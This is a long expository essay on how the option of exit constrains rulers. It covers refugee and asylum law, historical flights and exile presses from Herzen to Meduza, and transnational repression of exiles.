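The economist Charles Tiebout's *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956) described conditions under which people in the United States could get the local government they wanted simply by moving. Suppose one town charges each household $3,000 a year and has good schools and a swimming pool, while the next town charges $800 and does little more than mend the roads. Parents might choose the first and a retired couple the second. A town that charged $3,000 and only mended the roads would lose its residents, even if none of them voted or complained.

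Tiebout assumed that people can move freely, know what each town offers and have many towns to choose from. In his model, people live on income such as dividends, so they never have to stay near a job. One town's policies do not affect another's residents, and towns below their ideal size try to attract people.

A cleaner with no savings fails several of these conditions, because she needs to live near her work and may be unable to afford a deposit on a flat. Hirschman adds that racial discrimination made the right to move even more unequal in the United States, and he blames this inequality for ghettos and the partial ruin of big cities.

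Persecuted people face other obstacles. Their government may stop them from leaving, they may have no time to compare destinations, and a town that needs residents may still refuse them because of their religion. Skilled Huguenots came unusually close to Tiebout's ideal because several countries wanted them, but they risked slavery to reach those countries.

The model works even less well for states, because their policies affect their neighbours. A state's new army, for example, might harm the state next door in a way that a town's new swimming pool would not harm the next town. Hirschman imagined countries specialising in different attractions, such as wealth, equality or peace, so that each could keep the citizens who valued its speciality. He admitted that this was perhaps "too beautiful to be real", partly because one country's pursuit of power could ruin another's pursuit of peace.

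### Capital flight as a veto

Money can usually move more easily than people, but its owners may move it away from a good government as readily as from a bad one. Suppose an investment earns 10 a year at home and would earn 8 abroad. The owner has a reason to move it if the government takes more than 2, whether the tax pays for a palace or for schools.

Montesquieu and Smith were mainly concerned with oppressive rulers, whereas Hirschman worried about threats to twentieth-century reforms meant to help the poor. A foreign company might respond to a reform by moving a subsidiary, or a bank might refuse to renew a loan, but he thought the main threat came from a country's own wealthy citizens. By threatening to move their money abroad, they could block a reform or, if it went ahead, make it more expensive.

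He expected this to be worst in poorer countries at the edge of the capitalist world, and thought it helped explain why extreme inequality had survived repeated attempts at reform there. By his own account the theory was very simple, and it fitted an important group of small countries badly. Still, it exposes a problem with relying on capital flight for protection, since stopping money from leaving would help reformers as well as tyrants.

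### Evidence from scholars and cities

Most statistical research on Europe's political division is about creativity or growth, so it bears only indirectly on oppression. Mokyr collected data on 1,185 scientists and other creative people born between 1450 and 1750. Those born in 1500–1550 moved an average of 4.8 times, compared with 3.3 for those born in 1650–1700. This fits his idea that thinkers had less need to flee as rulers gave up trying to suppress them. But most scholars also moved to study or find work, and he could not reliably separate these reasons from flight. Division into many states also doesn't explain who moved most. Germans moved 5.1 times on average, but Italians, whose country was also divided, moved only 3.3 times, slightly less than the British.

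Cabello (2026), in *Divided into progress!*, comes closer to measuring persecution. He followed European cities from 1100 to 1900 and measured how divided the surrounding area was, roughly the chance that two random places nearby belonged to different states. He then compared cities, adjusting for differences such as population, location and language. Cities in more divided areas later had more religious diversity and more universities. They also produced more creative people in times of religious peace and saw a smaller decline during religious conflict.

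Cabello's explanation is that persecuted people found shelter in nearby states. Many Jews born in Italy, for instance, moved between Italian states. This is better evidence that people escaped oppression than that rulers became less oppressive, because a city can become diverse by taking in people whom its neighbours treat cruelly. Rulers could also stop people from leaving. Spain banned Castilians from studying abroad in 1559, soon after Protestant groups were discovered in the country.

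A city's own institutions may have mattered as much as the number of states around it. Serafinelli and Tabellini (2022), in *Creativity over time and space*, matched notable people born between the eleventh and nineteenth centuries with records of European cities. Creative people were more common in cities whose institutions protected political and economic freedoms and local autonomy, but a city's size and wages did not predict where they would cluster. Competition between states may have helped cities win those freedoms, but the pattern is also consistent with citizens winning them by bargaining with a single ruler.

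*Political Fragmentation and the Spatial Allocation of Human Capital* (2026) presents evidence that Europe's many borders kept highly skilled people from moving to other regions. A border that protected a fugitive scholar from the king's police could also make it harder for him to reach the best place for his work.

### War, serfdom and empire

Rulers competing with other states also needed soldiers. Koyama estimates that China had about 0.5 per cent of its population under arms in 1700, while France had 2 per cent in 1695, Prussia 4 per cent in 1750 and Sweden 8.5 per cent in 1707. If Sweden's soldiers were all Swedes, they made up between a quarter and a third of its adult men. Few of these men probably felt that competition between states had made government milder.

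War also counts against unified empires, however. Ko and colleagues point out that China had fewer wars than Europe but deadlier ones. Before 1750, five wars in China killed more than five million people each, compared with two in Europe. China's population fell by about 30 million, or a third, during the Mongol conquest. These rough figures suggest that a single empire keeps the peace better while it lasts, but that its collapse does more damage.

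War also helped to create serfdom, as in Domar's account of Russia. Rulers who competed for skilled refugees could therefore take away their own peasants' right to leave, and they did both to strengthen the state against its neighbours.

Having neighbours also allowed rulers to expel people they did not want. When Spain expelled its Jews in 1492, it needed other countries to take them in, as did the refugees themselves.

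Competition between European states harmed people outside Europe without protecting them from oppressive rule. Scheidel argues, in Koyama's summary, that this competition was the main reason European governments sent ships and men overseas. Many of the people they conquered or enslaved there had no chance of moving to a milder empire.

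## Who must let the fugitive in?

Frederick William of Brandenburg invited the Huguenots in 1685 and began turning away unskilled ones within months. He was free to do both, because no rule obliged one ruler to take in another's subjects. International law now gives people a right to leave their country, but still no general right to enter another.

### A right to leave, but nowhere to arrive

Article 13 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, adopted by the UN General Assembly in 1948, gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. Article 14 adds a right to "seek and to enjoy" asylum from persecution. An earlier draft would have obliged states to grant asylum, but Britain objected and the delegates changed the wording. So a person may ask for asylum and keep it if a state grants it, but no state has to. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights,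 a 1966 treaty, made the right to leave binding on its members, with exceptions for purposes such as national security, but it contains no right to asylum.

This gap mattered little to East Germans because West Germany already counted them as citizens. Most other people who escape a ruler depend on the 1951 Refugee Convention, which originally covered only people uprooted by events before 1951. A 1967 protocol removed that time limit.

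The Convention defines a refugee as someone outside their own country who cannot or will not return because of a well-founded fear of persecution for their race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. The fear can be well founded even if persecution is unlikely. The U.S. Supreme Court suggested in 1987 that a one-in-ten chance of being shot or tortured could be enough. The reason for the harm matters more than its likelihood. A farmer whose ruler takes 70 percent of what he produces has no claim if the ruler treats all farmers that way.

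Courts can widen the definition of a refugee by deciding what counts as a social group. In October 2024, the European Union's highest court held that, with the Taliban in power, being an Afghan woman was enough for refugee status. Many Afghan women already living in Europe then applied again, according to the European Union Agency for Asylum (EUAA).

Article 33 of the Convention, the rule of non-refoulement, forbids a state to return a refugee to a territory where her life or freedom would be threatened for one of the five reasons. She has no right to choose where she lives, and the state may send her to a safe country that will accept her. If there is no such country, the state in practice has to let her stay.

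The rule has exceptions for a refugee who endangers the host's security, or who has committed a particularly serious crime and is a danger to the community. The Convention also excludes war criminals and people who committed serious non-political crimes before they arrived. The word "non-political" matters because despots often call their opponents criminals. Extradition treaties commonly make a similar distinction.

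The bar on returning people to torture is stricter. The 1984 Convention against Torture forbids it whenever there are substantial grounds for believing that a person would be in danger of torture, whatever the motive and whatever the person has done, so even a deposed dictator's chief torturer could rely on it. The European Court of Human Rights applies a similarly absolute rule that also covers inhuman or degrading treatment. In 1996 it ruled that Britain could not deport a Sikh separatist to India, although the British government considered him a threat to national security. But a critic who faces ten years in a decent prison for writing a pamphlet would have to rely on the Refugee Convention, which allows exceptions.

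### From the border to a decision

Suppose a newspaper editor flees an autocracy after the police arrest her deputy, and hopes for asylum in the United States. She can't simply fly there, because consulates don't issue visas for claiming asylum and airlines face fines for carrying passengers without the right papers. So she flies to a country that will admit her and travels overland to Mexico's northern border.

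The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mullin v. Al Otro Lado* (2026) describes what happens next under American law. An immigration officer inspects her and finds that she has no visa. He would normally order her removal without a hearing, but if she tells him that she fears persecution or intends to apply for asylum, he must instead refer her to an asylum officer for a "credible fear" interview. There she has to show a significant possibility that she qualifies for asylum. If she fails, she can ask an immigration judge for a quick and limited review. If she passes, the law requires officials to detain her while they consider her full claim, though the government can release people on parole.

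She must then prove her case, perhaps with copies of her newspaper and testimony about her deputy. She may wait years for an answer. About 3.7 million people were waiting for asylum decisions in the United States at the end of 2025, according to the UN refugee agency's annual count (UNHCR, *Global Trends*, 2026).

Even if she proves that she is a refugee, the government does not have to grant her asylum. If it refuses, she can still claim protection under the American version of non-refoulement. This protection is mandatory for those who qualify, but the test is harder because she must show that persecution is more likely than not. With a 30 per cent chance of prison, she might qualify for asylum but fail this test.

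### Why there has to be a second state

The editor's own government can call her a criminal, but an American official decides her claim and can disbelieve the accusation. Non-refoulement binds the state she flees to, so it protects her only if that state is free to refuse her government's demand for her return. A small country that depends on its neighbour for gas or soldiers may hand her over despite the treaties it has signed, and some autocracies have agreed to return one another's dissidents.

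The definition of a refugee also assumes more than one state, since a refugee has to be outside her own country. If a single state covered the world, nobody could meet that condition, even if the Convention remained in force unchanged. A country's independence allows it to turn the editor away, but also to protect her from the people chasing her.

In his essay on perpetual peace, Kant argued for a right of hospitality, a stranger's right not to be treated as an enemy when he arrives in someone else's country. The inhabitants may turn him away only if doing so would not cause his destruction. He may visit and try to make himself welcome, but he needs a special agreement to stay as a guest. Kant reasoned that because the earth is a globe, people cannot spread out forever and must eventually put up with one another.

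Kant's condition closely resembles the principle of non-refoulement, which came a century and a half later. It is broader in one respect, since it seems to cover a stranger who would starve as well as one who would be executed. But Kant named nobody who could force a country to admit the stranger.

Hannah Arendt, the philosopher who escaped over the Pyrenees, was stateless from 1937, when Germany took away her citizenship, until she became an American in 1951. In *The Origins of Totalitarianism*, published that year, she argued that people had often lost their homes before, but that refugees between the wars could not find new ones. Rights that supposedly belonged to every human being depended on membership of a state willing to enforce them, so the stateless lacked what she called a "right to have rights".

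She proposed testing whether someone had lost this right by asking whether he would be better off committing a small crime. The police could jail or expel a stateless man merely for being in the country, but if he committed a burglary, he got a lawyer and a judge like any other thief.

Arendt did not think that having many states guaranteed refuge, because once they had divided up the whole earth, a person expelled from one could be shut out of all of them. She did not trust a world government to protect such people either, because an organised humanity might one day decide democratically that it would be better off without some of its members.

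UNHCR's *Figures at a glance* reports about 4.7 million stateless people, and many others go uncounted. The largest group is the Rohingya of Myanmar. About 1.2 million of them live as refugees in Bangladesh, which has never joined the Refugee Convention.

### Evian and the *St. Louis*

In July 1938, four months after Germany annexed Austria, delegates from 32 countries met at Evian in France to discuss the Jews trying to leave Germany and Austria. President Roosevelt had called the meeting and promised that no country would have to take more people than its existing laws allowed. Most delegates expressed sympathy and explained why they could do little. The Australian delegate said that his country had no real racial problem and did not want to import one. The Dominican Republic offered to take up to 100,000 refugees, but fewer than a thousand ever settled there.

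In 1938 Germany wanted its Jews to leave, after robbing them of most of what they owned. But few countries would admit them, and for many this was deadlier than the problem East Germans later faced. West Germany admitted all East Germans, but their own government stopped them from crossing the border.

The German liner *St. Louis* left Hamburg for Havana in May 1939 with 937 passengers, nearly all of them Jewish refugees. Cuba had cancelled most of their landing permits shortly before they sailed, and it let only 28 people ashore. The ship then sailed close enough to Florida for passengers to see the lights of Miami. The United States refused to admit them because its yearly quota of 27,370 people from Germany and Austria was full, and others were ahead of them on the waiting list. Canada also refused to take them.

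The ship turned back to Europe, where Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands agreed to divide the passengers. All but one of the 288 who went to Britain survived the war. Germany invaded the other three countries within a year, and 254 of the 620 passengers they had admitted died in the Holocaust.

### Keeping people from arriving

The Refugee Convention might not have saved the passengers of the *St. Louis*. In 1992 the United States began returning Haitians whom its coast guard had stopped at sea, without checking whether they were refugees. The Supreme Court allowed this the next year, holding that Article 33 does not govern what a state does outside its territory. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights reached the opposite result under its own convention. Italian ships had taken some 200 people from the open sea back to Libya, and the court held that Italy was responsible for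 them because they were under its control.

The American reading now applies to people standing at the border. From 2016 to 2021, officials at crossings from Mexico limited how many people could enter each day to claim asylum and stopped the rest just short of the border. In June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that someone still in Mexico has not arrived in the United States, so officials need not inspect her or let her apply. An editor waiting on the bridge therefore cannot yet apply for asylum, though she could if she waded across the river.

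The majority thought fears of encouraging illegal entry were overstated, since illegal entry is a crime and the policy only made people wait. Justice Sotomayor, in a dissent quoted by the Center for Gender and Refugee Studies, wrote that the ruling let the government "slam the door shut on all who are fleeing persecution". The Heritage Foundation's *Heritage Experts* replied that good asylum claims could continue. Both could be right, because the majority declined to say what would happen if a government used the same method to keep everyone out.

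A state that lets people in can still send them to another country without deciding whether they are refugees. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/463* (2026) made this easier for EU member states. Previously, a member state could reject a claim this way only if the applicant had a connection with a safe third country, such as family there. Now it is enough that she passed through one where she could have asked for protection, or that the third country has agreed to examine such claims. Germany could therefore send an Afghan to a country she has never seen, though such an agreement isn't enough for a child travelling alone. The Afghan would no longer have an automatic right to stay in Europe while a court heard her appeal, but Germany would have to delay her removal if there were a risk of refoulement.

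In the regulation's defense, the Convention never promised refugees a choice of country. The danger is that each state relies on the next to protect them. If the third country sends a refugee on to a fourth, Germany may not know.

Governments can avoid having to turn people away at the border or defend their refusal in court by paying a transit country to stop people from setting out. Rojas Venzor (2026), in *Foreign Policy Co-optation*, collected more than 300 security agreements on migration that ten European countries signed between 1990 and 2023. Two-thirds were with non-democratic governments, and over a third were with closed autocracies. Most linked migration to terrorism and organised crime, and few mentioned migrants' rights. The European countries were most likely to sign such agreements when right-wing populist parties were gaining support, especially if a left-of-centre government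 was in power and wanted to look firm.

After Italy made such a treaty with Libya, asylum applications in Italy fell from more than 30,000 in 2008 to 17,725 in 2009 and about 10,000 in 2010. The treaty collapsed in the Arab Spring of 2011. In 2022, joint patrols by Spain and Mauritania stopped more than 4,000 people from leaving Mauritania's coast. We can't tell from these numbers how many of the people stopped were fleeing persecution, because nobody examined their claims. Article 13 covers leaving "any country", so a democracy that pays for these patrols helps an autocracy restrict the right to leave.

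### Who gets in now

At the end of June 2026 the world had 41.7 million refugees, and 8.6 million more people were waiting for asylum decisions, according to UNHCR's *Mid-Year Trends*. Many were escaping wars rather than despots. About 65 per cent lived in a neighbouring country. Low-income countries, with 0.3 per cent of the world's economic output, hosted 18 per cent of refugees at the end of 2025.

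Governments gave some form of protection to 2.6 million people in 2025, slightly more than the year before. Most received it as members of a group or on a temporary basis, as Ukrainians did. Among people whose claims officials decided one by one, the share who succeeded fell from 55 to 43 per cent. Most EU countries had paused decisions on Syrians, who used to succeed often, so the fall doesn't mean that a similar claim had a worse chance than the year before.

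The fall in resettlement, in which a country flies in refugees from their first place of refuge, is easier to interpret. UNHCR recorded 81,800 arrivals through resettlement and private sponsorship in 2025, down from 188,800 in 2024, while an estimated 2.9 million refugees needed resettlement. Arrivals in the United States fell by 89 per cent to 11,500. In the first half of 2026, arrivals worldwide totalled 29,100.

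Some refugees have also lost the protection they had. About 1.9 million Afghans went back to Afghanistan in 2025, many because Iran and Pakistan had made it too hard to stay. Iran did this despite having signed the Refugee Convention.

The 27 EU members, Norway and Switzerland received about 332,000 asylum applications in the first half of 2026, 17 per cent fewer than a year earlier. Applicants succeeded in 31 per cent of first decisions, and EUAA estimates that 1.18 million cases were still pending at all levels. These figures mostly predate a new set of EU laws that took effect on 12 June. Applicants now usually go through a faster procedure if people of their nationality succeed no more than a fifth of the time, or if their country is on a common list of safe countries, which includes Egypt and Tunisia. An Egyptian dissident still gets an individual assessment, but has less time to prove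 a case that seems unlikely because Egypt is on the list.

The Brussels Times' *EU fast-tracks return rules amid sharp rise in migration expulsions* (2026) reported that on 1 October the Council of the EU announced member states' approval of rules for "return hubs", centres outside the EU for people with no right to stay. The hubs may only be in countries that respect human rights and non-refoulement. Euronews' *Can Europe's return hubs work without breaking its own human rights rules?* (2026) reports that rights groups doubt these safeguards will work in practice.

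The United States went further in January 2025, when President Trump issued a proclamation closing the asylum process to people who crossed the southern border illegally or reached a crossing without the right documents. A federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit (2026), held this unlawful in April. The court denied that the president could send people back "even to countries where they will most certainly face persecution", in a passage quoted by the Constitutional Accountability Center, which had filed a brief in the case. The government calls the proclamation indispensable for securing the border and says that people without credible claims have abused the system. The Supreme Court agreed on 13 November to hear the case, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court takes up case over Trump effort to suspend asylum access* (2026).

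### Is there a duty to admit?

The philosopher Joseph Carens argues in *The Ethics of Immigration* (2013) that a duty to admit refugees comes from the state system itself. States have divided up the habitable land and assigned nearly everyone to one state, so a fugitive has nowhere to live outside the system. In his view, states therefore share responsibility for people whom the system fails.

Christopher Heath Wellman defends a state's right to refuse even refugees in *Immigration and Freedom of Association* (2008). A person may turn down a suitor and a club may turn down an applicant, and he thinks a legitimate state has a similar freedom not to associate. He accepts that rich countries owe a great deal to persecuted people, but argues that they can meet this duty in other ways, such as protecting those people in their home countries, by force if necessary.

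Sending help abroad instead of admitting people works badly for someone fleeing her own government's police. Aid to her country may pass through that government, and a war to protect one person would kill more people than it saved. Michael Walzer, who generally defends a community's right to choose its members, concedes in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that some refugees need membership itself, which nobody can send abroad.

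Carens's argument has a different weakness, because a duty shared by all states does not determine how many people each must take. Suppose ten countries each owe places to 10,000 refugees, and nine refuse. David Miller argues in *Strangers in Our Midst* (2016) that the tenth may stop at 10,000, even though people with good claims will be left outside. If it had to take all 100,000, the other nine would gain by refusing, and its own voters might abandon asylum altogether.

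The refugees excluded by a fair-share limit did nothing to deserve it, and the limit is more convincing from Chad, which hosts 1.5 million refugees, than from a rich country that has taken few. It is also a better reason to limit resettlement than to send back someone who has already arrived, because returning the editor puts her in her persecutor's hands, while declining to fly in a refugee leaves her where she is.

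### One open door

The threat of exit can stop restraining a ruler even while a fugitive still has a good chance of being admitted abroad. The woman in the earlier example could live abroad on 70 after paying 20 to leave, so her ruler had to let her keep 50. Suppose she now has only a half chance of getting in, and would go to prison with nothing if sent back. Trying to leave is then worth half of 70, minus 20, or 15. Her ruler has to let her keep 30 anyway so that she can survive, so her threat to go no longer restrains him. With these invented numbers, exit stops protecting the people who stay once the chance of admission falls below about 71 per cent. An engineer whom several countries want may still be well above that figure, while a poor critic with no visa is probably far below it.

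Rescue needs much less, because a fugitive is safe if she can reach one country that is willing to take her and strong enough to keep her, even if every other country refuses. After Evian, one of the few places a Jew could enter without a visa was Shanghai, where war had left nobody checking passports at the port. About 17,000 German and Austrian Jews went there, and most of them survived the war.

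## What can exiles do against the ruler they fled?

An exiled newspaper editor can start publishing again once she finds one country willing and able to shelter her. Her old ruler can no longer raid her office, but he can still jail her sources and readers in his country.

### What a base abroad supplies

The staff of the Russian newspaper Novaya Gazeta split up after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Some left and founded Novaya Gazeta Europe in Riga, where the Russian authorities could not take away their office. Others stayed in Moscow. In the autumn of 2026 they lost the office they had used for 29 years, and they held their last editorial meeting on 9 November. They blamed pressure from the authorities and the security services, according to Meduza's *Novaya Gazeta closes after 33 years under state pressure* (2026).

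A foreign press can also protect a writer who never leaves home. In 1770 the Amsterdam publisher Marc-Michel Rey published *The System of Nature*, an atheist book by Baron d'Holbach, under the name of a dead member of the French Academy. The authorities in Paris burned the book, but d'Holbach continued to live and host dinners there.

Exiles need money, and some manage to bring their own. Alexander Herzen, a wealthy Russian who opened a Russian-language press in London in 1853, nearly lost his fortune when Tsar Nicholas I froze it. According to Herzen's memoirs, the Paris banker James de Rothschild got the money released by raising difficulties over a loan that Russia wanted. Montesquieu had expected mobile wealth to restrain rulers in much this way. The money Herzen recovered paid for a good deal of anti-tsarist printing.

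Organisers are safer abroad too. When Belarusians protested against a rigged election in 2020, the Telegram channel NEXTA Live told them where to gather. It had about two million subscribers, in a country of 9.4 million. The police in Minsk could beat the marchers, but they couldn't arrest the channel's editors, who worked in Warsaw.

A base abroad gives much less protection to sources inside the country. Exiled Russian outlets rely on undercover freelancers in Russia who use false identities and encrypted channels, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Keeping journalism in Russia's orbit*. Some reporting can be done without anyone in the country. When Ukrainian drones hit Russian oil refineries in 2026, the exiled outlet Mediazona mapped fuel supplies from bank records of purchases at petrol stations.

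### How banned pages got home

Books from Dutch presses entered France as loose sheets because buyers had them bound later. A smuggler could hide the pages of a banned book among those of a permitted one. French officials did not always search carefully. Malesherbes, who ran the royal censorship from 1750 to 1763, thought that someone who had read only officially approved books would be almost a century behind the times.

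Historians disagree about what these books changed. Robert Darnton argues that banned books, many of them more scandalous than philosophical, weakened respect for the monarchy. Roger Chartier objects that nobles who later fled the Revolution had read much the same books as the revolutionaries. He adds that the revolutionaries partly chose afterwards which thinkers to claim as their intellectual ancestors.

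Herzen's newspaper *Kolokol* (The Bell), which he founded in London with Nikolai Ogarev in 1857, printed only a few thousand copies. But smugglers carried it all over the Russian empire, and it had readers in Siberian places of exile and in the Winter Palace, according to The Moscow Times (2012). At its height, about a hundred letters a month came back, and Herzen used such material to expose officials' abuses and secret plans. *Herzen and The Bell in London* (2012) reports that *Kolokol* rivalled *The Contemporary*, a leading journal published legally in Russia, in popularity and influence.

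Herzen demanded freedom for the serfs in his paper *Kolokol*, and Tsar Alexander II freed them in 1861. But Alexander had told Moscow's nobles in 1856, a year before the first issue, that it would be better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait for it to abolish itself from below. *Kolokol* may have pushed the reform along, but it didn't start it. When Poland rose against Russian rule in 1863, Herzen took the Polish side, which lost him most of his Russian readers, as Parthé recounts in *For Their Freedom and Ours*.

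Lenin thought smuggling a newspaper could build a party. He and other Russian Marxists founded *Iskra* (The Spark) in Germany in 1900, and later moved it to London and then Geneva. They printed it on very thin paper, and couriers carried it in suitcases with false bottoms. Many copies never arrived, but the smuggling network mattered as much as the paper. A man who received *Iskra* in Kiev had to find a safe address, send reports back and recruit people to hand out copies, which was the work of a party organiser.

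From a house outside Paris, Jerzy Giedroyc published the Polish monthly *Kultura* from 1947 until his death in 2000, as well as books by authors banned in Poland. Travellers brought miniature editions into Poland, and in the late 1960s young mountaineers carried copies over the Tatra Mountains from Czechoslovakia. A Warsaw court sent five people to prison for this in 1970. After 1976, underground publishers in Poland reprinted many of Giedroyc's books and could make thousands of copies from a single smuggled one.

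*Kultura*'s clearest influence was on foreign policy. It argued that Poles should give up hope of recovering Vilnius and Lviv, which Poland had lost in the Second World War, and support independent Lithuanian, Belarusian and Ukrainian states. Many exiles thought this was treason, but Giedroyc could take unpopular positions for decades because he didn't need votes. Poland's governments after 1989 largely followed the advice, and in 1991 Poland was among the first countries to recognise an independent Ukraine.

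### Distance and quarrels

People who leave can lose touch with what matters at home. Jane Esberg and Alexandra Siegel studied the tweets of Venezuelan activists before and after they went into exile. Once abroad, the activists criticised the regime more harshly and called more often for foreign intervention. They also wrote less about local grievances such as failing public services, which may have made them less useful to Venezuelans living with those problems.

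Exiles also quarrel with one another. Pierre Bayle's brother died in a French jail, but Bayle's worst enemy was a fellow Huguenot in Rotterdam, the pastor Pierre Jurieu. Jurieu wanted to overthrow Louis XIV, suspected Bayle of helping the French king, and campaigned against him until Bayle lost his teaching post in 1693. At a congress of Russian Marxists in 1903, Lenin proposed cutting *Iskra*'s editorial board from six people to three. The quarrel helped split the party into Bolsheviks and Mensheviks, and within months Lenin's opponents controlled the paper. The Polish government in exile, based in London from 1940, divided into rival camps in 1954 and took 18 years to reunite.

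### Refuge for a future despot

Foreign governments can give exiles much more than an office. In April 1917 Germany carried Lenin and about thirty companions across its territory by train, hoping that they would take Russia out of the war. They did. But although Lenin had depended on presses beyond the tsar's reach, his own government issued a decree to close hostile newspapers within days of seizing power that autumn.

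Ayatollah Khomeini, the exiled Iranian cleric, sent sermons home from Iraq on cassette tapes. In 1978 the shah persuaded Iraq to expel him, but he moved to a village near Paris, where he had good telephone lines and crowds of foreign reporters. He returned to Tehran in triumph four months later. His government jailed and executed its opponents, and its agents pursued others abroad. In 1991 they killed Shapour Bakhtiar, the shah's last prime minister, at his home outside Paris.

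A host country therefore can't tell from a person's persecution how he would govern. Perhaps it shouldn't try, because limiting asylum to future democrats would require officials to guess the politics of people who may never hold power.

### Exile media today

Russia's exile media are probably the largest in history. The Center for European Policy Analysis counted 131 active projects in 2026, including one-person YouTube channels. It estimates that between 5.8 and 8.4 million people in Russia use them regularly in a given month, and that the total could reach 17 to 25 million during a crisis such as a military call-up. JX Fund's *Innovation as the Driving Survival Force* (2025) gives a similar figure for the regular audience, 6 to 9 per cent of adults. Both figures are rough because people who hide their location to read a banned site are hard to count.

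Meduza, founded in Riga in 2014, is the best known of these outlets. In *Making the Kremlin sad* (Brain, 2026), Meduza's editor, Ivan Kolpakov, estimates that it has ten to twelve million readers a month, a figure that doesn't separate readers in Russia from those in other countries. He says Russians may still read Meduza "for now", but may not donate to it, comment on it or post its links. Since September 2025, people have risked a fine for deliberately searching for material the state calls extremist.

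Some readers have responded by unsubscribing from an outlet's channel and searching for it by name when they want the news. JX Fund's interviewees call this the "Belarusian scenario", because readers in Belarus did it first. Donors find it harder to hide their support. By November 2026 Russian authorities had opened at least two criminal cases against people who used rouble bank cards to give to a 2023 fundraiser for political prisoners. Meduza's *More than 7,500 donors to a political prisoner fundraiser could face prosecution* describes how many others could be charged.

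The threat to donors makes outlets more dependent on grants, and in 2025 the United States cut most of its support. American money had made up as much as 40 per cent of the exiled Russian outlets' combined budgets. It had provided only about 15 per cent of Meduza's budget, but Meduza still cut everyone's pay and laid off 15 per cent of its staff, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Media blackout* (2025). Meduza appealed for another 15,000 people to give at least €8 a month, which would bring in about €1.4 million a year.

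JX Fund found that medium-sized and large Russian outlets lost only 6 per cent of their budgets on average in 2025. The loss was smaller than many had feared, but the figure excludes outlets that had gone dormant. Grants still supplied nearly four-fifths of the surviving outlets' income. Of the 23 projects whose staff CEPA interviewed, 18 had laid people off over the previous year. The Reuters Institute's *As grant funding dries up, exiled newsrooms are finding hope* describes how newsrooms from Cuba and Myanmar have also had to look for new income.

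Belarusian exile media had about $37 million in 2024, more than a third of it for Belsat, a television channel that Poland funds. Iranians watch Iran International and BBC Persian through satellite dishes, which are illegal but common. Hong Kong's exile media are much smaller and include Photon Media, which a former Hong Kong journalist runs from Taiwan. A 2024 law in Hong Kong makes it a crime to give money to named fugitives.

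Foreign grants can also damage exiles' credibility. In Robinson's *Russian media-in-exile faces existential crises* (2026), a 25-year-old Muscovite said that after hearing about Meduza's American money, she saw it as a mouthpiece for foreign governments. She also said that some exile journalism insulted ordinary Russians. Meduza replies that more than 90 per cent of its funding supports the organisation as a whole rather than particular coverage. The Moscow Times' *Here's Why More Russians Don't Read Independent Journalism* (2025) recommends more reporting on topics such as schools and health care, and a less relentlessly negative tone. But journalists can struggle to judge what readers want when, as Kiseleva puts it in *Still listening*, they write for an audience "they can no longer see clearly".

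Host countries can also restrict exiles' work and residence. Latvia revoked the licence of the exiled channel TV Rain in December 2022, after a presenter seemed to say that the channel had helped Russian soldiers get equipment. The channel moved to Amsterdam, and a Latvian court overturned the decision in 2025. That year Germany ended its humanitarian visa programme for Russian journalists and activists. In 2026 Latvia restricted long-stay visas for Russians. Many journalists had been renewing these visas every year, and some had chosen them over asylum because they still hoped to go home.

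Exile media have not changed Russian policy on the war, but sometimes a regional outlet exposes a local failure and embarrassed officials fix it. These cases, which CEPA describes as rare, are examples of exiles restraining officials on behalf of people who stayed.

### How rulers reach across a border

Transnational repression is when a state acts against its critics in other countries. In 1978 an assassin in London fired a poisoned pellet into the leg of Georgi Markov, an exiled writer whose radio broadcasts mocked Bulgaria's rulers. Markov died four days later, and Bulgaria's secret police were almost certainly responsible.

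Some governments now hire criminals to kill exiles, as CIVICUS's *Transnational repression* (2026) notes. In October 2025 an American court sentenced two Russian mob leaders to 25 years each for plotting on Iran's behalf to murder the journalist Masih Alinejad in New York. Some governments have also abducted exiles. In 2021 Belarus used a false bomb threat and a fighter jet to force a Ryanair flight from Athens to Vilnius to land, then arrested a passenger, Roman Protasevich, who had edited NEXTA.

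Spyware can expose an exile's contacts without anyone crossing a border. It reads messages on the phone itself, so encrypting them in transit does not help. In 2018 researchers in Toronto found spyware on the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident in Canada who had been exchanging messages with the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. That October, Saudi agents killed Khashoggi in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul, where he had gone for papers he needed to marry. At least 74 countries bought commercial spyware between 2011 and 2023, according to an American intelligence assessment quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *"Transnational Repression" and U.S. Policy*, though not all of them used it on exiles.

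Governments can also put pressure on exiles with less effort, through their travel documents and their families. Belarusian embassies stopped renewing passports in 2023, so an exile whose passport expires may be unable to travel or extend a residence permit. Hong Kong has cancelled the passports of activists abroad and offered rewards of up to HK$1 million for information leading to their arrest. In 2025 its police charged the father of one of these activists, Anna Kwok, with handling her money.

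Governments can also try to have an exile arrested abroad through Interpol, which passes information between the police forces of its 196 member countries. A member can ask Interpol to issue a Red Notice, a request that other countries find a person and hold them for possible extradition. Interpol has no power to arrest anyone, and its constitution forbids political cases. But it generally presumes that a member's accusation is sound, and the task force that checks requests has only 45 people to review more than 10,000 Red Notices a year, or roughly one per person every working day, in addition to other kinds of request.

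*Collaboration and Resistance* (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, 2026) describes Red Notices against exiles that got past Interpol's checks. Interpol issued Red Notices in 2025 against two Salvadoran human rights lawyers living in Spain. It later withdrew them as politically motivated, but the lawyers still had to fight extradition before they received asylum in 2026. Croatia detained the Turkmen activist Aya Niyazova on a Red Notice in 2022, and Polish border guards stopped her on the same notice three years later.

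Leaked documents showed that Interpol approved 90 per cent of Russia's requests even after it added special checks in 2022. About half of the people who asked Interpol to remove a Russian notice succeeded. We can't conclude that half of all Russian notices were political, because people with a strong case are more likely to complain.

### Counting the attacks

Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan work for Freedom House, which keeps the best-known count of these attacks. They recorded 126 incidents in 2025, bringing the total since 2014 to 1,375, committed by at least 54 governments. China committed the most in 2025, followed by Vietnam and Russia, according to The Jakarta Post's *Transnational repression worsened last year* (2026).

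Freedom House counts only direct, physical acts, such as killings, assaults, abductions, detentions and unlawful deportations. It does not count spyware on an exile's phone or a police visit to her mother. It usually counts ordinary immigration detention only if the detention ends in deportation or there is evidence that a foreign government asked for it. Its total therefore leaves out most of what exiles face day to day.

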